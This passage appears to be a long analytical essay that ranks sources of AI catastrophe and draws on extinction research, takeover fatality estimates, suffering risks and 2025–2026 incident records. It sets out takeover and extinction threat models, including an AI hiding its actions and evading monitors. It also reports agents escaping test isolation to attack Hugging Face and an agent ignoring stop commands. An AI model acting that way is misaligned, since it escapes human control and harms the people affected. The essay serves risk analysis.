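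Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. The Debrief quotes another RAND researcher, Edward Geist, as saying that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to, but would need more and bigger bombs.

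Pathogens are a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could repopulate the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI system would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary climate change would also leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The system would have to organise their production without international monitors noticing.

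Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained its power and equipment had died.

He says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. That is a strong reason to rank mistakes last at this threshold, and a reason to rank unintended war lower. Terrorists could have the intent, but they would still need to reach isolated survivors while society collapsed around them. A misaligned system that could run factories and power stations without people would have a much better chance.

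RAND's analysis may be too strict in requiring an aim to cause extinction, though. In Critch's production web scenario, extinction is a side effect that nobody intends. The analysis is therefore less reassuring about an economy that no longer needs people than about a deliberate attack.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues against RAND that AI could take control first and cause extinction later. It points to the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender. The group argues that an AI system that gained control in a similar way could then take any amount of time to cause extinction. It also questions why a more capable system would use only the three methods that RAND studied. A commenter replied that the group should have offered a concrete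 alternative.

The objection about control is the more persuasive of the two. If it is right, the difficulty of killing eight billion people who are free to hide and resist is weak evidence about the danger to people who have already lost control. The objection applies less to terrorists, because they would not govern the survivors.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

In a 2020 study, Rodriguez estimated how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation of a collapse. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely after a disaster that killed half of humanity but left buildings and the climate intact. With 90% dead, widespread damage and a severe change in climate, she still thought it very unlikely. Even with 99.99% dead, which would leave about 800,000 people, she thought it fairly unlikely. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of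 survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

The survivors could live at first on stored food and other supplies, perhaps for a year or more, while they learned to farm and fish. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez acknowledges that well-equipped expeditions have starved in places where local people lived comfortably. But survivors would be scattered across different regions, and humanity would die out only if every group failed.

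If *n* groups each have a chance *q* of dying out, independently of one another, then

P(extinction) = *q*^*n*

Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would almost always die out.

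The result depends on the groups failing independently. Droughts and local wars mostly affect groups separately, but a worldwide change in climate or a disease that reached every region would threaten them all at once. An AI system that searched for survivors would be worse still, because it could keep looking until it found every group. Rodriguez's argument is therefore most reassuring about terrorism and war, and least about a misaligned system that remains active after the collapse.

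She also set aside slower routes to disaster, in which survivors rebuild under lasting tyranny or never regain modern technology. The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised on the wider project, also thinks civilization would probably recover, but worries that using up easily mined coal would make it harder to industrialize again. History is only a partial guide to recovery. P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse* presents a book on how past civilizations fell, with a chapter by Haydn Belfield on recovery and existential risk, and notes that today's world also faces unique challenges.

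Recovery matters most to people who accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument about extinction. As 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarises it, extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On this view, an engineered pandemic that killed two billion people would be terrible, but nearly all of humanity's future would remain if the survivors rebuilt. The more likely recovery is, the smaller terrorists' share of long-term risk.

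### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Survivors of an AI takeover would have much less chance to rebuild, but there might be many of them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, they would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the subject very speculative.

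The largest danger in Greenblatt's account is industrial expansion. AI systems that did not care about people at all might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, killing everyone as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a preference at about 85%. It might come from training, or from a trade with aliens or other AI systems that wanted humans to survive. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight preference, if present, would not be enough, for example because the systems were racing one another or were too impatient to accept any delay.

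After some adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% for the takeover itself, since killing people might help the systems win or keep power. That makes roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 points and brings the total to about half. The average covers a wide range of outcomes, and some takeovers might kill almost nobody.

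Critics think Greenblatt is too hopeful about whether AI systems that took over would care about people. One commenter gave no more than a 10% to 15% chance that they would care even a little, because training that made them care would probably also have prevented the takeover. Greenblatt reasons that indifferent systems with all the power would kill everyone, so this estimate would raise the chance of extinction after a takeover to at least 85%. Another critic expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. Richard Ngo was closer to Greenblatt and thought many people would live reasonable lives after about half of takeovers.

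This disagreement affects what an estimate of extinction implies about the chance of AI takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If takeover were the only route to extinction and a quarter of takeovers led to it, the chance of takeover would have to be more than 40%. If nine in ten did, it would have to be more than about 11%.

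Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement over the death toll should not change what most people do, because humanity would lose power and most of its potential future either way. This is a good argument for people who care mainly about the long term. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want a better estimate, since a takeover that killed 90% of them would be almost twice as deadly as one that killed half.

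### Whether human takeover would be worse than AI takeover

If a human takeover would be much worse than an AI takeover, misuse could be the greater long-term danger even if it were less likely to end in a loss of control. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, though he presents his argument as a rough note.

Davidson expects a typical AI system to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people can still gain from both. Developers, he says, can reward an AI system for kindness and honesty far more consistently, and can monitor what it does and even what it thinks.

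But the AI systems and people that seize power are not typical. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control. Davidson thinks it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values, because a system could want good things for the world and still refuse to be corrected. A person who took over the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed or ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also expects AI systems to make fewer disastrous blunders than human rulers, although a ruler could avoid many by taking advice from AI.

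He gives some reasons on the other side. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting results, which could leave them with goals that have little value to people. A ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would also have less reason to mistreat anyone.

Commenters on an earlier version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, disputed its premise. One of them, apparently Hubinger, wrote that Davidson is right only if alignment turns out to be easy, because difficult alignment would make an AI takeover more likely and worsen the values of the system that took over. Another pointed out that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. He thought an AI takeover was far more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since almost nobody wants humanity to die out and people living under a dictator would keep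 some chance of a better future.

A defender of Davidson's view replied that a ruler like Hitler might kill more than 95% of humanity if AI could replace the people he depended on. The critic answered that most of what people want, including love, status and even fear, has to come from other people. No one knows how satisfying a ruler would find AI company.

Hubinger's point most clearly affects the ranking. If alignment is easy, AI takeover is less likely, which moves human takeover up the ranking, and on his view AI takeover would also be less bad. If alignment is hard, AI takeover would be both more likely and worse, which would move human takeover down. Davidson's mention of sadism and revenge also raises the possibility of outcomes worse than extinction, which the next section covers.

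### Counting present people or all future people

The invented example below combines these judgments. Someone who counts only deaths among the eight billion people alive today will care most about expected deaths. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live will care much more about the chance of a permanent loss, meaning extinction or a lasting loss of control.

| Outcome | Chance | Average share of people who die | Chance the loss is permanent | Expected deaths | Chance of a permanent loss |
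|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic (misuse) | 10% | 20% | 1% | 160 million | 0.1% |
| Human takeover (misuse) | 4% | 1% | 50% | 3.2 million | 2% |
| AI takeover (misalignment) | 3% | 50% | 90% | 120 million | 2.7% |
| Gradual disempowerment (structural) | 3% | Close to 0% | 60% | Close to zero | 1.8% |
| Nuclear war after a false warning (mistake) | 2% | 25% | 2% | 40 million | 0.04% |

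Misuse ranks first by expected deaths, with about 163 million, followed by misalignment, mistakes, and structural risk. Misalignment ranks first by the chance of a permanent loss, at 2.7%, followed by misuse at 2.1%, structural risk at 1.8%, and mistakes at close to zero. Pandemics account for 98% of the expected deaths from misuse but less than 5% of its chance of a permanent loss. If a takeover by humans were impossible, misuse would make up only about 2% of the long-term risk.

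Small changes to the disputed figures would reorder the sources again. Misalignment would also lead by expected deaths if an AI takeover killed more than 68% of people on average, which is above Greenblatt's estimate but well below his critic's 89%. Misuse would lead by permanent loss if humanity failed to recover from more than 7% of the pandemics, though that would be hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's findings unless survivors often stagnated permanently. Misuse would also lead if a permanent human takeover were at least 30% worse than the other permanent losses, as someone who agreed strongly with Davidson might believe.

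Expected deaths are an incomplete measure even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Gradual disempowerment causes close to zero expected deaths in the example, but billions of living people might lose their incomes and their say in government. A dictatorship could also make most people's lives much worse while killing few of them. Counting quality of life as well as deaths would move human takeover and structural risk up the list.

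## Which sources could lead to outcomes worse than extinction

Many people think some fates are worse than death, and a future where vast numbers of beings live in misery could likewise be worse than extinction. Researchers call the danger of such a future a suffering risk, or s-risk. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define it as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far.

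*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) counts an outcome as an s-risk only if the suffering would exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. It therefore excludes factory farming, even though people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Suffering could reach that scale if civilization spread through space. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds.

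An s-risk is not always worse than extinction. Suppose a future civilization has 10^20 people, of whom 1% suffer terribly and the rest are happy. Someone who thinks happy lives can make up for miserable ones might prefer this future to extinction, even though it contains 10^18 miserable people, but would prefer extinction to a future in which most of the people who ever lived were miserable.

### Side effects, deliberate harm and nature

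Baumann divides s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when the most efficient way to achieve another aim causes suffering as a side effect, as happens on a smaller scale in factory farming. Agential s-risks come from somebody who wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as hunger and disease among wild animals on many planets.

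Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. AI could cause either of the other two kinds of s-risk, but it could also prevent suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence in sole control of the world could prevent almost any such outcome if it had the right goals.

### What an indifferent AI might create

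A misaligned system that killed everyone for raw materials would also end human suffering. The amount of suffering after that would depend on what the system did next.

An indifferent AI system might build workers that can feel pain. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide behavior, since it does so in many animals, and an indifferent system would have no reason to look for a kinder way. The workers might also feel little happiness. They cite a theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive emotions encourage people to play, which builds skills and friendships. A system that used workers for fixed tasks might need only the negative emotions.

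The system might also simulate people or animals in enough detail that the simulations are conscious. Bostrom calls harm to such simulations "mindcrime". The Center for Reducing Suffering gives the example of an AI that runs simulations to predict what people would do in a conflict.

Both possibilities depend on whether software can suffer, which nobody knows. An indifferent AI could easily create huge numbers of suffering minds if very simple programs can suffer, but there might be far fewer if suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-awareness.

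Competition could produce workers who suffer, even without a misaligned system. Bostrom imagines an economy run by digital copies of human brains and notes that anxious or unhappy copies might do the most work. Companies with happier workers would then lose business. Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this relies on happiness and productivity being correlated.

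### Rulers who want people to suffer

Someone who used AI to seize power might want to hurt people. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people who score very high on traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism often rise to power, and gives Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. With obedient AI, a ruler like this might control the whole world with nobody left to restrain him, and might escape death by copying his mind into a computer.

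Althaus and Baumann say that specific scenarios are speculative and that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as war and extremism, is fairly weak. They also note that historians may find more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good.

A ruler need not be a sadist to inflict suffering on purpose. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay that Althaus helped to write, is about people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. Such people may think it morally good to make their enemies suffer. The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people that looked for respondents who gave all three of these answers:

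- If hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- Evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever.
- At least 1% of humanity deserves this.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from torturing someone, but a ruler with obedient AI could act on such a belief without persuading anyone else to help.

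According to the essay, the long-term influence of fanatics is uncertain, but they are more likely to die out than to take over the world. The three authoritarian states it describes as clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) together produce about 0.5% of the world's output. But fanatics might permanently keep a small share of power, and if they controlled even 1% of the reachable universe, they could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

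Writers such as Bryan Caplan had already studied whether totalitarian rule could become permanent. Past totalitarian regimes rarely fell to protests at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. If AI kept a ruler alive indefinitely, his death would not end the regime, and if technology made defense much easier than attack, even a stronger neighbor might be unable to remove him. The fanaticism essay focuses on what rulers believe because one fanatic with a superintelligent AI might not need a state.

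### Threats between powerful AI systems

Conflict could also lead to deliberate suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda at the Center on Long-Term Risk for preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, including conflicts over threats.

Suppose one AI system demands resources worth 10 points to another and threatens it with a 100-point loss if it refuses. The target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the first system will follow through. If the first system has made itself unable to back down but the target puts the chance at 5%, the target will refuse, the first system will carry out the threat, and both may end up worse off than if they had made a deal.

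Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that misjudgments are especially likely between AI and people, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and its workings hard to interpret. Two AI systems might understand each other better, particularly if each could inspect the other's code, but they would also have reasons to hide their strengths and plans.

Such a conflict could become an s-risk if the target cared about suffering, because its opponent could threaten to create suffering minds. The threat would not work on a system that didn't care, so alignment does not remove this danger and could make a system easier to extort. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that developers need to address failed bargaining separately from alignment, and cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems.

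### When alignment almost succeeds

A system that shared most human values might fill space with minds like ours but get something important wrong, which some researchers call a near miss. For example, it might try to create happy people but misunderstand happiness, and create people with severe depression. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to create minds like ours.

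An AI that learns from what people have valued in the past could fail in a similar way. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs would give women improper dreams. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI could treat such values as more important than preventing pain.

The worst near miss would be a system that had an accurate description of human values but, because of a small error, worked to bring about the opposite. People make similar errors. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a hacker's email "legitimate" when, he later said, he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply did more damage than a nonsensical one would have.

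Developers could guard against a simple reversal with repeated checks. Sotala and Gloor also describe a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that a small error could not direct it towards what people most want to avoid. They suggest backup goals that would take over if the main goal failed a safety test, but warn that a backup goal of reducing suffering could encourage other systems to make threats.

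The invented example below shows how partial progress on alignment could reduce one danger and increase another. In it, an indifferent AI causes extinction 50% of the time and astronomical suffering 1% of the time, while a near miss causes each 10% of the time. Successful alignment still leads to astronomical suffering 0.5% of the time, because a cruel ruler might control the AI.

| Work on alignment | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Success | Extinction | Astronomical suffering |
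|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 89% | 1% | 10% | 44.6% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 40% | 26% | 1.7% |
| Extensive | 10% | 2% | 88% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

Going from little work to a moderate amount cuts the chance of extinction by more than 18 percentage points but raises the chance of astronomical suffering. Extensive work reduces both. The rise in the middle row depends on near misses being more likely than indifferent AI to cause astronomical suffering. This is uncertain, because a system that had learned some human values might avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, while an indifferent one would have no such limit.

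Even a system that followed its instructions correctly could cause an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that tries to maximize total happiness. It might settle space using robots that suffer rather than take longer to design ones that don't, because by Bostrom's estimate each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, also warn that aligning AI with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

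### Why the order differs from the order for extinction

A powerful AI system could cause extinction just by being indifferent to people, but astronomical suffering requires a future full of minds and some reason for them to suffer. A dictator usually wants subjects, and a nearly aligned system may create people, so the number of people they would kill understates the danger from both.

In the previous section's invented example, human takeover had a 4% chance, half of such takeovers were permanent, and AI takeover had a 3% chance. Suppose one in eight permanent human takeovers and one in 20 AI takeovers would cause astronomical suffering, and a quarter of AI takeovers would cause extinction.

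| Source | Extinction | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (AI takeover) | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| Misuse (human takeover) | Close to zero | 0.25% |

Misuse ranks first for suffering, although misalignment ranks first for extinction. The fanaticism essay suggests that the very worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI, which would also put misuse first. If nearly aligned systems were common, the figure of one in 20 for misalignment might be too low. At one in 12, the two sources would tie.

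Structural risk is harder to rank. It would include competition that makes it profitable to use workers who suffer, and AI systems that threaten each other while faithfully serving their owners. Mistakes would probably rank last, because a false warning or an accidental release could kill many people but would not fill the universe with suffering minds. A developer's mistake that gave an AI the wrong goal would count as misalignment.

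### Whether such outcomes are likely enough to matter

Sotala and Gloor say the probability of s-risks is comparable to that of extinction, but give no number. Baumann leaves the likelihoods open and describes his examples as informed guesses.

There are good reasons to expect a kinder future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilization able to settle space could probably also make its people's lives worth living. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, and a writer named West describes people as "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, people could give up factory farming out of laziness. West acknowledges that the desire for efficiency could also lead to suffering, for example in simulated game worlds whose characters can feel pain.

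Carl Shulman offers a different reason for optimism. Suppose future civilizations use some of their resources to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and some to produce suffering. If equal amounts of each require equal resources, even a slight preference for pleasure would leave more pleasure than suffering. This is a good argument that happiness would outweigh suffering, but it doesn't rule out an astronomical amount of suffering. Efficient ways to produce suffering would also make threats more powerful.

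Other doubts concern what people can do about the distant future. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that the effects of most actions fade over years or centuries, though it accepts that AI could change this by making a dictator immortal. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as only "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities, which does not imply that the risk is small.

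People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about the ranking. In the example above, the chance of extinction is 0.75% and the chance of astronomical suffering is 0.4%, so suffering is the larger concern for anyone who thinks it is more than about 1.9 times as bad as extinction. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might put the ratio at 2. If a future of happy people is worth +1, extinction 0 and an equally large future of misery −1, then misery is twice as far below the happy future as extinction is.

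If all the suffering minds were digital, and there were only a one in ten chance that software could suffer, the ratio would have to exceed about 19. Extinction would then matter more to the classical utilitarian, but it would still matter less to someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. That person might even oppose some efforts to prevent extinction, since measures that reduce one of these risks may increase another (Knutsson, 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*).

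## What the record of AI harm so far shows about future catastrophe

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can rank the sources of risk by counting past ones. Among the smaller harms recorded so far, such as frauds, faulty decisions and break-ins by AI agents, misuse and mistakes account for far more than misalignment does. These counts are a doubtful guide to catastrophes, because each source's share of large disasters probably differs from its share of small harms.

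### How the databases classify harm

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from AI in use, modeled on databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report, which editors then review. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,828. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that covers 1,600 of these incidents and uses a language model to label each one by cause, intent and severity.

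The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects them with software that searches the world's news every day. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Language models assign these labels, and they use "hazard" broadly. Recent hazards include a forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Norway's limits on new data centers.

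The AI Incident Database also publishes a breakdown of 988 incidents by MIT's risk categories. The last column of the table matches those categories to the four sources compared here.

| Category | Incidents | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | Misuse |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 84 | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 6 | Misuse |
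| AI that does not work reliably | 253 | Mistakes |
| Misalignment, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare | 8 | Misalignment, in part |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 | Mixed |
| False information | 109 | Mostly mistakes |
| Privacy and security | 76 | Mixed |
| Overreliance on AI, and social, economic or environmental harm | 40 | Structural, in part |

The figures 6, 8 and 40 are what remains after subtracting the published subtotals. Misalignment therefore accounts for at most 8 of the 988 incidents, or less than 1%.

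In the same breakdown, AI is listed as the main cause of 699 incidents and people as the main cause of 281. The AI label covers any harm that comes from a system's own decisions or output, including harmful content, so it doesn't show that the system acted against anyone's wishes. The breakdown also has 416 incidents that are classified as intentional and 560 as unintentional. Since 699 and 416 add up to 127 more than the total number of incidents, at least 127 count as both intentional and mainly caused by AI.

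Deliberate harm makes up a growing share of reports. People who classified 100 early incidents by hand labeled 72 as accidents and four as deliberate or expected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that about half of all reported incidents were intentional. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to unreliable AI fell. Much of the change comes from tools that imitate faces and voices. TechRound reports that deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents in the database for 2025.

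Severity is harder to summarise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each type of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The number of incidents with moderate or high scores for several types of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Simple totals count every incident equally, regardless of severity. One entry from the spring of 2026 concerns scammers who used a fake picture of a couple's missing puppy to ask for a vet's fee. Another concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part.

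### Which harms people report

Some harms are more likely than others to be recorded, and this reporting bias makes the mix of reports differ from the mix of harms. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives an example from his work as an editor of the AI Incident Database. After noticing reports of faked political videos in Kosovo, he searched the local press and worked backwards to find earlier cases. Of the 25 incidents of political influence that the database added between May and July 2026, 14 were about Kosovo. A similar search elsewhere might have found just as much, so the count does not show that a country of under two million people suffers more than half the world's AI-made propaganda.

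The bias probably favors misuse over the other sources. A deepfake scam has a victim who can complain and a video that journalists can show, but a structural harm may have neither. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, cites a Bank of Korea study of youth employment. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment among Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The study could not separate AI's effect from other causes. Even if AI caused most of the losses, there might be no single event to report as an incident.

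Misalignment is also easy to miss, because the first signs may appear inside a company. Only 22 of the 988 classified incidents happened before a system's release, but several of the most worrying cases of 2026 happened during tests, and the public learned of them because a developer or a victim chose to disclose them. Incident databases would also miss any case in which a system successfully hid what it had done.

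Growth in reports is also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. But the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, and it says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. If reports rose by 50% in a year when AI use tripled, the number of reports per use would halve.

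### How strong the evidence is for each kind of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, assesses evidence published before December 2025. It divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and in each category it finds better evidence for the smaller harms than for the largest ones.

On malicious use, it describes AI-enabled fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images as well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Criminals and state-linked groups also use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is much less direct. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice build such weapons, but it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back.

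Among malfunctions, invented facts and faulty code are common and easy to demonstrate, but loss of control is not. The report concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for it but are improving in relevant areas. It also warns that models increasingly recognize tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. Most of the cases described below came after the report's cutoff date. They make it harder to dismiss loss of control as purely theoretical, but none meets the report's definition, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control.

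In its systemic category, which covers jobs and human autonomy, it finds no effect on overall employment so far, some signs of falling demand for early-career workers, and early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. None of this is direct evidence of whether competition could lead to war or a permanent loss of human influence.

The report calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". They may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. A ranking based on today's evidence has the same problem, because it favors the risks that are easiest to observe early.

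### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

The best-known misuse case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, a group reportedly linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work. The other cases in the table involved AI agents that acted without permission.

| Case | Who acted | What they affected | How far it spread |
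|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Human attackers using Claude Code | Companies and government agencies | About 30 targets, with a few successful break-ins |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Outside organisations | Three organisations; harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems |
| Australia, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent | A health department website | One website |
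| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents | An AI company's systems | One company |
| Trajectory Labs' tests, October 2026 | Publicly available models whose developers remain unnamed | Epoch AI's website and employees | One organisation |

The figures for Anthropic's tests come from an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026, and those for Hugging Face come from METR's investigation the following month. Agents have also caused trouble in everyday use. Atherton's list includes one that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite her commands to stop. Another, inside Meta, reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees.

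None of these cases came close to a catastrophe. The misuse case reached the most organisations, and the attackers had chosen their targets. In the other cases, nobody had asked the agents to attack the organisations they affected, so the damage is weaker evidence of what agents could do if they, or the people directing them, wanted to cause as much harm as possible.

### What each label explains about the Hugging Face break-in

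OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on hacking tasks and believed it had isolated them from one another and from the outside world. METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. To METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

Misalignment best describes the immediate cause, because OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company and they did so for a purpose of their own. Misalignment explains why the agents looked beyond their assigned tasks, and it suggests better training as the remedy.

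The break-in was also possible because OpenAI's isolation failed. Anyone who blames the staff who set up the test would call it a mistake and recommend stronger barriers and better monitoring. The World Internet Conference similarly distinguishes the two companies' cases, saying that OpenAI's model got around controls, while Anthropic's models reached outside systems because the test environments were misconfigured. The same behavior can therefore look more like misalignment or more like a mistake, depending on how good the barrier was.

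Structural pressure on developers to build and test more capable agents quickly could explain why two rival companies had similar failures within a few months of each other. But they could also have made the same error for technical reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that either would have been more careful without a competitor.

Misuse fits the attack least well, since no person chose Hugging Face as a target. The agents' abilities still create a risk of misuse, because a criminal who controlled the agents could have ordered the same attack.

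A database that allows only one main cause per incident has to leave most of this out. Under MIT's categories, the cause would probably be AI, but the intent is unclear. MIT defines a harm as intentional if it was the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the agents may have expected to break in even though OpenAI didn't expect them to.

### Why the rarest incidents may matter most

Even a complete and unbiased record could mislead someone who ranked the sources by number of incidents. In a hypothetical example, type A causes 10,000 incidents a year, and each has a 1/*x*² chance of killing more than *x* people. Type B causes only ten incidents a year, but each has a 1/*x* chance of killing more than *x* people. For each type, the expected number of incidents a year that kill more than *x* people is the yearly number of incidents multiplied by that chance.

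| Deaths exceeded | Type A, per year | Type B, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Type A causes far more of the incidents that people would see in an ordinary decade, because type B incidents are a thousand times rarer. The two types are equally likely to cause an incident with 1,000 deaths, and type B is more likely to cause larger ones. A catastrophe with a million deaths is a thousand times more likely to come from type B. Statisticians say type B has a heavier tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly as the size increases.

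Fraud may resemble type A, because scams are common but each usually harms a limited number of people, and a scam a million times larger is hard to imagine. Cyberattacks, weapons and misaligned agents are rare in the databases and may resemble type B, because a successful attack or an uncontrolled system can spread. These classifications are judgments about how the harms work, since nobody has measured the tail for any of them.

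More years of data would help only slowly. Suppose type B causes 100 incidents over ten years and none kills more than 100 people. If the chance that an incident kills more than *x* people is 1/*x*, a decade like this has a 37% chance of happening. If it is 1/*x*², the chance is 99%. Such a decade would therefore multiply the odds in favor of the second formula by only about 2.7, even though the first formula makes an incident that kills more than a million people a million times more likely.

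The example also assumes that a catastrophe is a larger version of something that has already happened. That may be true of a cyberattack on power grids, but it is less clearly true of a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover, which might require abilities that no system in the record has had.

### What incidents can show, and the case for giving them more weight

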